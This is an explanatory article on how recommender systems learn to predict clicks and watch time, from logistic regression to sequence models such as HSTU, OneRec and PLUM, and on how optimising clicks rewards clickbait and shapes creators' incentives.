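# How recommender systems learn to predict engagement, and what goes wrong when they optimise clicks

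## What is a recommender system, and what does it try to predict?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for one person from a collection too large for them to look through. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products, adverts or other people's accounts. Social networks, shops, streaming services and search engines all run recommender systems, often several at once. YouTube, for example, has one set of recommendations on its homepage and another in the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. When YouTube began building its system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and shared links. By 2021, according to YouTube, recommendations drove more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions.

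A recommender system predicts behaviour. Given a user and a video, it estimates how likely the user is to click, how long she will watch and whether she will press "like". These measured interactions, along with others such as comments and shares, are called engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academic and industry specialists, describes ranking by predicted engagement as among the most common designs in the industry and cites disclosures from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X that they rank this way. The design requires a long record of how people responded to what the site showed them, but no theory of what they like or why. A system can therefore predict engagement very well and still serve its users badly if they click on things they don't value.

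### The stages of one recommendation

When someone opens a video site, it has a few hundred milliseconds to choose what to show from a catalogue that may contain billions of items. A model that needs a lot of computation can't score them all in that time, so large platforms work in stages, with fast methods first and slower ones last. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes a typical process in which retrieval selects thousands of candidates, a light "pre-ranking" model cuts them to hundreds, and a heavier model puts those in order. *RADAR* (2025) describes the same stages for video platforms, with roughly a thousand items left after retrieval and the low hundreds after pre-ranking.

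Retrieval, which many engineers call candidate generation, has to be crude. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes an earlier YouTube design with only two stages, candidate generation and ranking. According to The Morning Paper's blog summary of the paper, the first stage cut millions of videos to hundreds. A neural network turned the user's watch history, searches, location and demographic details into a list of numbers. Every video had a list too, and the system picked the videos whose lists were closest to the user's. This search is fast, but it leaves out most of what the platform knows about each video.

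The ranking stage can use more of that knowledge because only hundreds of videos remain. A model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and the site sorts the candidates by score. A re-ranking step may then spread out videos from the same source, since a repetitive page can hold attention today but put people off over the following months. Sites also apply policy rules. Moderation removes forbidden items before candidate generation starts, and YouTube demotes videos that its classifiers label "borderline" (close to breaking its guidelines), regardless of their engagement signals.

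Some recent systems, such as OneRec, replace the whole cascade with a single model that generates recommendations directly. The ByteDance team kept the stages but ran them inside one shared model, arguing that ranking relies on detailed information about each candidate and that quality can drop substantially without it.

### From a row in the log to a score

Each time the site shows an item to a user, that counts as one impression. A page with twenty videos makes twenty impressions, and the platform can log each one as a row. The example row below uses invented numbers.

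| Part of the row | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| User | Tennis videos watched in the past week | 6 |
| User | Share of recommended videos clicked in the past month | 4% |
| Video | Topic | Tennis highlights |
| Video | Length | 12 minutes |
| Video | Age | 2 days |
| User and video together | Earlier videos watched from this channel | 3 |
| Context | Device | Phone |
| Context | Time of day | 21:10 |
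| Label | Did the user click? | Yes |

Each line above the last is a feature, an input to the model that describes the user, the item or the context. The last line is the label, the outcome the model should learn to predict. Real systems use many more features of the same kinds. YouTube lists device, time of day, watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and "not interested" presses among its signals, and its 2016 ranking model used hundreds of features. The most informative described what the user had done before with the same video or similar ones.

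If the log held 10,000 impressions exactly like this one and 700 of them had ended in a click, we could estimate a 7 percent chance of a click on the next. But with hundreds of features, almost every row is unique, so a model has to pool evidence from rows that match only in part, such as those for other tennis fans, other two-day-old videos or other evenings on a phone. It does this with internal numbers that training adjusts to fit the predictions to the logged labels as closely as possible. YouTube's 2016 system had about a billion of these numbers and learned them from hundreds of billions of examples.

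When our visitor opens the page, the site assembles the same kind of row for every candidate, but without the label, which the model estimates. If the label is a click, the estimate is the click probability, the predicted chance that this impression will lead to a click. The click-through rate, by contrast, is an observed average, clicks divided by impressions. Models trained on other labels make other predictions. In YouTube's 2016 design, each clicked row also recorded how long the user then watched, and the model used this to predict expected watch time. Many current systems make several predictions at once for each candidate.

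Several predictions cannot sort a list until something combines them into one number, the ranking score. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper from Google, describe the usual method as a hand-designed formula, for instance a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the prediction for one behaviour, and each w is that behaviour's weight. In another invented example, a click has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 10. One video has a click probability of 0.12 and a like probability of 0.002, so its score is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A second video has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01, so its score is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. The second video ranks higher, although people are less likely to click on it. Wu and colleagues cite Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou as users of hand-designed formulas, and report that YouTube has launched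 a learned function for this step.

The word "weight" has two meanings, which people often confuse in public arguments about "the algorithm". A feature weight is a number the model learns from data, and it sets how much a feature, such as six tennis videos in the past week, changes a prediction. A behaviour weight is a number, usually set by people, that determines how much a predicted behaviour, such as a like or a reply, counts in the ranking score.

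### Why behaviour displaced star ratings

The labels used to train a recommender can come from asking users for their opinions. For years, the standard example of a recommender was a site that collected star ratings and predicted the ratings users hadn't given. Researchers call such ratings explicit feedback because users give them deliberately. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a platform logs without asking users anything, such as clicks and watch time.

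Few people give explicit feedback, and the opinions of those who do are unrepresentative. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, a 2009 post, showed that the overwhelming majority of the site's videos had a five-star rating. People rated what they loved and mostly ignored the rest, so the stars did little to distinguish one video from another, and YouTube publicly questioned how useful they were. Data on behaviour is much more plentiful. YouTube said in 2021 that its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. It still surveys viewers about whether a video was worth their time, but so few answer that a model has to predict how everyone else would have replied.

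Todd Yellin, then a Netflix product executive, also saw a large gap between how people rated titles and what they actually watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017). His example was a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. In 2017, Netflix replaced the stars with thumbs up and thumbs down, which are still explicit feedback. It also replaced the star rating beside each title with a percentage match based solely on the member's viewing habits and behaviour, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. When someone admires the documentary but watches the comedy, it is not obvious which one a recommender should count as her preference.

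Behaviour is hard to interpret even without such a conflict. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes the difficulties in building a recommender for television shows. There is no reliable negative feedback, because a viewer who did not watch a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out. The positive evidence is noisy, because a purchase may be a gift and the person in front of the television may be asleep. Watching something more often also does not mean liking it more, since someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely likes every week.

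Their remedy was to separate preference from confidence. For each viewer and show they recorded the amount watched, r, so that r = 0.7 for 70 percent of a show and r = 2 for a show watched twice. They set the preference to 1 if r was above zero and to 0 otherwise. They then gave each preference a confidence of 1 + αr, and α = 40 produced good results in their experiments. With that value, the confidence is 29 for a show watched to 70 percent, 81 for a show watched twice, and 1 for an unwatched show. Training weights the model's squared error on each pair of viewer and show by this confidence, so a mistake about a show watched twice counts 81 times as much as an equally large mistake about an unwatched one. The scheme handles uncertainty about a single observation rather well, but it cannot correct for behaviour that recurs for reasons other than liking, because repetition raises the confidence.

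### Proxy objectives and A/B tests

The log does not record whether users were satisfied. Covington and colleagues wrote of YouTube, in a line quoted by The Morning Paper, that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction", so they modelled noisy behaviour instead. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. For example, a town library wants people to read but cannot see them reading, so it counts loans. This works as a rough gauge because borrowed books often get read. But if the librarian starts choosing stock to raise the count, she will buy more films and thin picture books that families return the next day. Loans will then rise while reading stays the same, and the count will no longer be a fair measure of reading.

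Platforms know about this problem. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes the director, Beaupré, as saying that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He says YouTube aims for long-term user value, which it measures by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. Coming back is a better proxy for value than a click, arguably a much better one, but it is still a behaviour used to estimate a judgement.

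Proxies matter most when a company decides which changes to keep, which it does mainly through A/B tests. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a changed version of the system while others keep the existing one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the change. Netflix tests nearly all proposed changes to its product this way, including new recommendation algorithms. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that Netflix tested the switch to thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016, and that thumbs drew 200 percent more ratings than stars.

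That figure is solid evidence that people give thumbs ratings more readily than star ratings. Netflix argued that more ratings would lead to better suggestions, which is plausible, but the figure measured only rating activity, not whether people then enjoyed what they watched more. An A/B test gives trustworthy evidence only about the quantities its designers chose to measure.

A company that tests all its changes this way will tend to keep those that raise the measured quantity and drop those that lower it. If a platform keeps twenty changes over a few years and each raises watch time by only half a percent (invented numbers again), watch time ends up about 10 percent higher. If some of those changes also made viewers slightly less glad they came, no one would have had a reason to reject them, so satisfaction could fall without anyone intending it. Incentives also favour raising usage. Moehring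 and colleagues note that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers.

The choice of measure can reduce this problem. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes tests aimed at keeping members subscribed and at medium-term engagement, and subscribers who feel cheated can cancel. A site funded by advertising has no monthly subscription payments to show whether its users are satisfied, though it also loses money if they stop visiting.

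## How does the system learn how much each feature counts?

Logistic regression is the simplest model that learns by fitting its predictions to the log. Large platforms relied on it for years, and the much bigger models they run now still use its rule for correcting errors.

### One prediction and one correction

Logistic regression multiplies each feature x by a feature weight w and adds the results to a constant, the bias b:

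z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum z can be any number, positive or negative, so a second formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The probability is 0.5 when z = 0, and it approaches 0 as z falls and 1 as z rises. A yes-or-no feature has the value 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't, so its weight is added to the sum only when the feature applies.

Suppose the bias is −3.0 (the numbers here are invented). With no other feature present, the click probability is 0.047. Our visitor watched this video's channel last week, and that feature has a weight of +1.5. She also ignored this video when the site showed it to her before, and that feature has a weight of −0.8. So z = −3.0 + 1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3, and the click probability p is about 0.091.

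The weights act on the odds of a click, p/(1 − p), and affect the probability only through the odds. A weight of +1.5 multiplies the odds by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, whatever the values of the other features. The change in probability depends on the starting point. The same weight would raise a video's click probability from 0.047 to 0.18, but from 0.90 to only 0.98.

To learn the weights, the system needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The usual one is the log loss, where y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if she didn't:

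loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Only one of the two terms applies to each prediction. If the model predicts 0.091, the loss is about 0.10 if our visitor doesn't click and about 2.4 if she does. If it had predicted 0.001 and she clicked, the loss would have been 6.9, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Calculus then gives the direction in which to move each weight. The slope of the loss with respect to z is p − y, and the slope of z with respect to a weight w is its feature x, so the loss falls if the weight moves like this:

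w ← w + η(y − p)x

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose η is 0.1 and the visitor clicks. The error y − p is 0.909, so each active weight rises by about 0.091. Weights for features absent from the row don't change, because their x is 0. The bias rises too, because it behaves like the weight of a feature that is always 1. The bias becomes −2.909, the channel weight 1.591 and the weight for having ignored the video −0.709. If the site scored the same row again, z would be −2.027 and p about 0.116.

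If she had not clicked, each active weight would have dropped by only 0.009. A click therefore moves the weights ten times as far as a non-click, but at a click probability of 9 percent there are about ten non-clicks for every click, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. A weight stops drifting when the model predicts as many clicks as there were across all the impressions in which its feature is present.

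The single step also raised the weight for "shown before and ignored", although having ignored the video probably didn't make her click on it. The rule spreads the correction over every feature present, whether or not it mattered. The weights begin to reflect how much each feature matters only after many impressions, in which the features appear in different combinations.

### Billions of weights, and most of them zero

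*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described how Google used logistic regression to predict clicks on search adverts. Google used these predictions, together with advertisers' bids, in the auction that determined which adverts appeared and at what price.

A linear model can't multiply a word or a country by a weight, so each possible value becomes a separate yes-or-no feature, such as one for each word in a query and one for each word in an advert. Google's model had billions of weights, but any one impression typically had only hundreds of nonzero features. This sparsity keeps the work manageable, because each prediction adds up a few hundred numbers and each correction changes a few hundred weights. The system could process each example just once, as it arrived.

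Most of these features were very rare. In some of the models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of training examples, and a weight learned from one impression is mostly noise. The Google team used FTRL-Proximal, an algorithm that keeps a weight at exactly zero until the accumulated corrections for its feature pass a threshold. A simpler rule, which ignored a feature until it had appeared a set number of times, left about three times as many non-zero weights as FTRL-Proximal did at the same accuracy.

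Rare features also need a different learning rate. McMahan and colleagues explained this with ten coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. It makes sense to take smaller steps as evidence builds up, but if one coin is flipped constantly and another hardly ever, a single shrinking rate would slow the learning about the rare coin on the strength of flips of the common one. So they gave each feature its own rate:

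ηᵢ = α / (β + √(sum of the past squared slopes for feature i))

Here the slope is (p − y)x, the quantity in the update rule with its sign reversed, and α and β are constants that engineers tune. The system adjusts a feature's weight in small steps if it has already corrected that weight many times, and in large steps if the feature is new. The team measured error as the share of pairs of one clicked and one unclicked impression in which the model scored the unclicked one higher. Separate learning rates cut this error by 11.2 percent, in a setting where the team considered a 1 percent cut large.

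They also reduced computation by training on less data. Clicks are rare, so each one is more informative than a non-click. They kept every search in which someone clicked on an advert but only a fraction r of the others, and multiplied the loss on those by 1/r so that the model wouldn't overestimate the probability of a click. McMahan and colleagues also compared predictions with observed click-through rates and corrected any systematic gap, but warned that the feedback loop in such a system rules out theoretical guarantees about the effect of that correction.

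A weighted sum also can't make the effect of one feature depend on another, however much data it learns from. Suppose people like long videos on a television but avoid them on a phone. A linear model adds one weight for length and one for device, so length can't count in a video's favour on one device and against it on the other. An engineer could add a feature for "long video on a television" by hand, but there are far too many possible combinations to do this for all of them.

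Facebook used decision trees to find useful combinations of features automatically. A decision tree puts each impression through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. A leaf might stand for "longer than ten minutes, on a television, after eight in the evening". Each leaf then becomes a yes-or-no feature in a logistic regression, which learns a weight for it. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reported that the two methods together outperformed either one alone by over 3 percent.

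### Embeddings and YouTube's deep network

When every video has its own yes-or-no feature, the model can't apply what it learns about one tennis match to another. YouTube's retrieval avoids this problem by comparing learned lists of numbers, called embeddings, because similar videos can have similar embeddings.

A system might describe each video with a list of two numbers (invented again). A tennis final might be (0.9, 0.1), a tennis lesson (0.8, 0.3) and a film about baking bread (0.1, 0.9). If a viewer has watched the final and the lesson, the average of their lists, (0.85, 0.2), can represent her taste. The system can score a candidate video by multiplying its list by hers, position by position, and adding the products. A new tennis video at (0.9, 0.2) scores about 0.81, and the baking film scores about 0.27. Real lists are much longer, and no engineer decides what any position means.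 The numbers start random, and training adjusts them. Videos that the same people watch tend to end up with similar lists, even if their titles have nothing in common.

Older recommenders that used matrix factorisation also learned a list of numbers for each user and each item, but they predicted only from the product of those two lists. *Covington 2016*, a set of reading notes, describes YouTube's 2016 design as a generalisation of that method because it could use arbitrary features and transform them non-linearly.

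The transformation happens in hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. That small change is enough to deal with the long videos. Let x₁ be 1 for a long video and 0 for a short one, and let x₂ be 1 on a television and 0 on a phone. A network with two hidden units and invented weights could be:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

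h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z = −3 + 2h₁ − h₂

Short videos get z = −3 on either device. A long video on a television activates only h₁, so z rises to −1 and the click probability is 0.27. A long video on a phone activates only h₂, so z falls to −4 and the probability is 0.02.

The last line of this network is still a logistic regression, with h₁ and h₂ as its features. The network also learns by the same rule. Each number w in it, including those in the embeddings, changes by η(y − p) times the amount z changes per unit change in w. In plain logistic regression, that amount is x. In a deep network, a procedure called backpropagation calculates it layer by layer, starting at the output.

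Covington and colleagues built YouTube's 2016 ranker this way. Its inputs included the embedding of the candidate video, the average embedding of videos the user had watched, the languages of the user and the video, the time since the user last watched something on the same topic, and the number of times the site had already shown the user the candidate. Neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs, so the engineers converted each numerical feature to a value between 0 and 1 according to its place in that feature's distribution. They also supplied the square and square root of that value to help the network learn curved relationships. The final layer was a logistic regression that gave longer watches more weight, so its output estimated watch time.

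The user's past behaviour towards the same video or similar ones was so informative because it connects the user to the video. In a linear model, a feature that describes only the user, such as her age, adds the same amount to every candidate's score and so cannot change their order. A feature that describes only the video, such as its length, changes its score by the same amount for every user. Personal ranking must therefore come from features that connect the two. One such feature, "videos watched from this channel", works for every channel in the catalogue, even when the video was uploaded an hour ago and no one has clicked on it yet. Covington and colleagues made a similar point about how well such features generalise across items. They also found it important to include past impressions, because a video that the user has just seen and passed over should drop down the page the next time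 she loads it.

To see how much the hidden layers helped, the engineers took pairs of impressions that had appeared on the same page, one clicked and one not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the watch time of the clicked one as mispredicted. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) reproduces their results for networks of different sizes:

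| Hidden layers | Share of watch time mispredicted |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| One layer of 256 units | 36.9% |
| One layer of 512 units | 36.7% |
| One layer of 1,024 units | 35.8% |

The model without hidden layers is linear. Most of the improvement came with the first 256 units, and quadrupling them to 1,024 gained only about another percentage point. Adding more layers also helped. The Morning Paper notes that the deep network also beat linear and tree-based methods at predicting watch time. Still, random guessing would mispredict about half of the watch time on this measure, so even a layer of 1,024 units leaves much about a person's next click unexplained.

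### Models that read the sequence of actions

The YouTube ranker learned its own embeddings, but people still designed many of its inputs. For example, someone had to decide to count the tennis videos a user had watched, and to count them over the past week. Newer models drop most of these counts and take in the events themselves in order, such as one video watched to the end, the next skipped, and the one after that liked.

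Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta argued in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) that a model given the whole sequence can infer the counts and ratios, so they removed the numerical features entirely. Features that change slowly, such as a user's language or the creators she follows, remain as entries added to the sequence only when they change. The network, HSTU, is related to the transformers behind language models. In such a network, a mechanism called attention compares an item with every earlier item, gives each earlier item a relevance score, and adds up information from them in proportion to those scores.

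Standard attention makes the scores sum to one, which loses information about how strong a viewer's interest is. If only tennis videos are relevant to the candidate, a viewer with ten of them in her history and a viewer with one produce the same average. Zhai and colleagues did not make the scores sum to one, so the total grows with the number of relevant videos and reflects the strength of the interest, which a hand-made count used to supply. In a test on synthetic data, this raised the share of cases in which the right item appeared in the top ten from 6.2 percent to 8.9 percent.

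To rank with HSTU, the system arranges the user's history as alternating items and actions, adds the candidate as the next item, and predicts the action that will follow. Retrieval uses a similar model to predict the next item. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) points out that both tasks are therefore forms of next-token prediction, in which a model learns to guess the next element of a sequence, as language models do. The ranking model still outputs several predictions per candidate, which the system must combine into a ranking score.

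Predicting the next item is hard when there are billions of items and more arrive every minute. Kuaishou and YouTube both solve this by giving each video a semantic ID, a short series of codes that runs from coarse to fine. The first code might stand for sport, the first two for racket sports, and the full series for one video or a few very similar ones. The model generates an ID one code at a time, much as a language model generates a word in pieces, and the system looks up the matching video. Similar videos share their first codes, so the model can apply what it has learned about existing videos to a new upload that resembles them.

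Both companies derive the codes partly from content, such as images and text, and partly from behaviour, by grouping videos that the same people watch. In one of YouTube's tests, the model's top ten predictions included the right video 14.4 percent of the time when the codes used behaviour, and 12.6 percent when they didn't.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's single-model system. Its input includes the user's last 20 interactions, 256 earlier ones with high engagement, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. Each interaction includes details such as playing time, likes, follows and dislikes. The model still uses some conventional features, such as the user's age and gender. It first learns to predict the videos that users responded to. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to generate videos that a separate reward model scores highly.

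YouTube's PLUM starts from a language model. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, took a version of Google's Gemini and trained it further on a mixture, half of it watch histories and half descriptions of videos, so that it could handle semantic IDs alongside words. They then trained it to predict the IDs of videos that users had clicked on, with this loss:

loss = −Σ r(user, video) · log P(next code | context, history, earlier codes)

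This is the log loss again, extended from two possible outcomes to many. The number r is a hand-designed reward that reflects how good each click was. It is closer to a behaviour weight than a feature weight, because it determines which clicks the model learns most from, not how a feature affects the prediction. In practice, to save computation, the team used r to choose which clicks to train on and then counted those equally. PLUM only retrieves candidates, and other models rank them.

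The companies tested all of these systems on live traffic:

| System | What it predicts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU, ranking (Zhai and colleagues) | The user's action on a candidate | Meta's existing ranker | Main engagement measure +12.4%, main consumption measure +4.4% |
| HSTU, retrieval (Zhai and colleagues) | The next item | Existing retrieval without HSTU as an added source | Engagement +6.2%, consumption +5.0% |
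| OneRec (*OneRec Technical Report*) | The next videos, as semantic IDs | Kuaishou's multi-stage system | Time in app +0.54% on Kuaishou, +1.24% on Kuaishou Lite |
| PLUM, long videos (He and colleagues) | The clicked video's semantic ID | Existing retrieval, allowed equally many extra candidates | Click-through rate +0.76%, views +0.80%, satisfaction +0.06% |
| PLUM, Shorts (He and colleagues) | The clicked video's semantic ID | Existing retrieval, allowed equally many extra candidates | Click-through rate +4.96%, views +0.39%, satisfaction +0.39% |

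These percentages can't be compared across companies, because each company chose its own measures and tested against its own existing system. Meta does not name the two events it measured, and the 12.4 percent in the paper's abstract is the largest of its live results. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) credits OneRec with a 1.68 percent rise in total watch time, which is different from time in the app. The companies also ran and reported their own tests. Still, the results were all in the same direction, and the baselines were strong. Meta's was the product of years of work by hundreds of people.

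Nearly every result in the table measures engagement. The exception is PLUM's satisfaction figure, which hardly changed for long videos. Whether PLUM's recommendations did better than those of the model it was competing against also depends on the measure. For long videos, people clicked on PLUM's suggestions 1.42 times as often and watched a fraction of each that was 1.32 times as large, but they spent only 0.72 times as long per view, probably because PLUM was suggesting shorter videos. We can't tell from the click-through rate whether that is an improvement.

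It is tempting to credit these gains to the general knowledge in language models or to a better grasp of what videos are about. The companies' own experiments suggest that behaviour accounts for much more. When Zhai and colleagues gave their retrieval model only the content of items, it placed the right one in its top 100 in 11.6 percent of cases, against 36.9 percent for the full model. He and colleagues trained four versions of PLUM, with and without the initial language training and with and without the further training on YouTube data. The measure was how often the next day's watched video was among the top ten guesses:

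| | Without further training on YouTube data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from random numbers | 19% | 27% |
| Starting from a language model | 23% | 28% |

A language model helps if nothing else does, but after the training on watch histories and video descriptions it adds only one percentage point.

Dropping hand-made features also takes more computation. Meta's older models could still do better than HSTU when computation was limited, because when an engineer supplies a useful count, the network doesn't have to discover it. With more computation, the older models levelled off while HSTU kept improving. Other companies have since taken the same approach. X's 2026 ranker also works from the sequence of a user's actions, and Kuaishou's *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) cites generative recommenders for live streaming and for the company's shopping service.

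### What a feature weight does and does not mean

The channel weight of +1.5 means that, among past impressions that were otherwise alike, the odds of a click were about 4.5 times as high when the user had watched the channel in the previous week. This is a correlation, and several things besides liking the channel can produce it, so the weight doesn't establish that she likes the channel or that people click because they know it.

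A feature's weight doesn't reliably show how much the feature matters, partly because features overlap. Suppose everyone who watched a channel last week also subscribes to it, and no one else does. The two features always appear together and receive identical corrections, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0 predict the same clicks as 0.75 and 0.75, or as 2.5 and −1.0. In real logs the overlap is rarely perfect, but it is often large enough to make the split between two related weights close to arbitrary. A weight of zero is also ambiguous, since in Google's system it might mean that the feature made no difference or that it was too rare for the algorithm to include.

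A weight can also reflect something the model has no feature for. If people mostly use the site on their phones when they are bored on a train, and click more because they are bored, "phone" will get a positive weight even though using a phone does not make anyone more interested in tennis. The log also covers only what the previous system showed. If that system recommended cooking videos mainly to keen cooks, "cooking" can get a high weight that would not hold for everybody else.

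None of this harms the predictions as long as conditions stay the same, because correlation is enough for forecasting. But it matters when someone uses the weight to decide what to change. To find out whether a channel's name makes people click, a platform would have to run an A/B test with and without the name.

In a deep network, no single number shows how much a feature counts. In the small network above, video length entered both hidden units with a weight of +1, yet a long video raised z by 2 on a television and lowered it by 1 on a phone. In YouTube's 2016 system, a video in someone's history affected the score through its embedding, the average that included it and every hidden unit after that. In HSTU, the contribution of a tennis match watched on Tuesday depends on the candidate and the rest of the history. A claim that "the algorithm gives watch history a weight of 30 percent" therefore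 doesn't match any number inside such a model. A behaviour weight in a hand-designed formula, by contrast, is one number that an engineer can look up.

To find out how much a deep model relies on a feature, engineers usually remove it, retrain the model and measure how much worse the predictions get. Zhai and colleagues did this with Meta's older ranker, removing its hand-made features and leaving only the raw inputs that HSTU uses. They measured error as log loss relative to that of a model that always predicts the average rate. For the main engagement event, the older ranker's error rose from 0.498 to 0.505, a large increase by the company's standards. HSTU's error was 0.485 without the hand-made features. The older ranker therefore relied a good deal on features that HSTU could do without, although both models were predicting the behaviour of the same people.

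## What goes wrong when the target is the click?

Viewers decide whether to click on a video before seeing any of it, based only on its title, its thumbnail (the small preview image) and perhaps the channel's name. A click is good evidence that these made the viewer curious, but weak evidence about the video itself. A model that predicts clicks accurately will give high scores to videos with enticing titles, whether or not the videos live up to them.

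### How clickbait wins

In an invented example, a tennis channel can give the same video either of two titles. "Highlights of the second set" gets 50 clicks per 1,000 impressions, and 40 of those viewers watch most of the video. "Nobody expected what he did at match point" gets 120 clicks per 1,000 impressions, but 100 of those viewers leave within ten seconds because nothing remarkable happens.

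Every click counts the same in training, whatever the viewer does next, so the model will learn a click probability of 12 percent for the teasing title and 5 percent for the plain one. Both predictions are correct, but a site that ranks by click probability will rank the teasing title higher, even though it leads half as many viewers to something they wanted to watch.

*News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), a post for Facebook, defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got a lot of clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher in the feed. But when the company asked people what they preferred, 80 percent of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. The post doesn't give the size of the survey, but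 the result is plausible, because people can click on a teasing headline out of curiosity and still wish the feed had fewer of them.

Creators can tailor their videos to the model without understanding how it works. They can see how many views each upload gets, try different titles and keep the ones that draw more views. YouTube admitted in 2012 that its earlier system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" as an example.

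A click model has some defence against misleading titles. A viewer who feels cheated may ignore the same channel next time, and features such as "videos watched from this channel" will then lower the channel's scores for her. But this takes repeated disappointments, and a new channel starts with no record. If she becomes warier of every title on the site, the model will learn only that she clicks less.

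### What creators do when engagement decides who is seen

The tennis example changes only the video's title. Creators also choose how good to make the video, and better videos also get more engagement. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) use game theory in *Clickbait vs. Quality* to work out how creators competing for recommendations would divide their effort between quality and what they call gaming tricks, such as sensational titles.

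Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality q and its level of tricks g. In the simplest version of the model:

engagement = q + g

user's utility = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks. The baseline α is the utility she would get from an item made with no effort, compared with doing something else. The cost of tricks, γ, is at least 0 but below 1, so tricks raise engagement at a lower cost than quality does. The platform shows the user the item with the highest engagement among those that give her a utility of at least zero. The chosen creator gains 1, and every creator bears the cost of what he made. Immorlica and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only his own choice.

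These formulas were written for retweets, which posts can attract with offensive language. The same reasoning applies to clickbait if g measures how sensational the title is and a user with negative utility leaves the platform.

One might expect creators to choose between quality and tricks, but in this model the two rise together. Tricks are cheaper, so a creator adds them first, until the user is on the point of leaving. To raise engagement any further he has to add quality as well, to make up for the extra tricks. The least quality that keeps her is:

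q = max(0, g/t − α)

With t = 1 and α = 1, a creator can use one unit of tricks with no quality, but needs a quality of 0.5 to use 1.5 units and a quality of 1 to use two. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality never falls as tricks rise if all users have the same tolerance and tricks cost something to produce. On this account, we should expect well-researched documentaries with lurid thumbnails.

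They also looked for the pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry the author of each tweet in their feeds seemed. They used anger as the measure of tricks and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The two were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. I would not rely much on this test even if the correlations were stronger, because likes are a form of engagement, and people may like an angry tweet because they share the anger.

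### Why making tricks harder can lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users have equal tolerance, the average quality of what people consume falls as γ rises and tricks become harder. A creator will never put in more than 1 unit of effort, because that is the value of being shown. The most competitive items need both tricks and quality, so when tricks take more effort, less is left for quality. With t = 1 and α = 1, the best item worth making has a quality of 1 when tricks take no effort, but only a third when γ = 0.5.

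Solving their equations for two creators gives the following averages for the item that a user sees, again with t = 1 and α = 1:

| How the platform ranks | Cost of tricks (γ) | Average quality | Average utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| By quality alone | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | Any | 0 | 1 |

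Quality and utility move in opposite directions here. When tricks take no effort, creators make good items but add so many tricks that users get no net benefit. When tricks take a lot of effort, the items are poor but less irritating. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer have to spend effort working out what to game. In this example that would raise quality but leave users worse off, so it is a weak argument for publication if the aim is to help users, though there may be better ones.

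Random recommendation does surprisingly well for a similar reason. It doesn't reward creators for tricks or quality, so they make the minimum and the user gets the baseline α. Under engagement ranking, competition uses up some or all of that baseline. When all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendation if α is above zero. If α is zero or less, users get nothing under either method.

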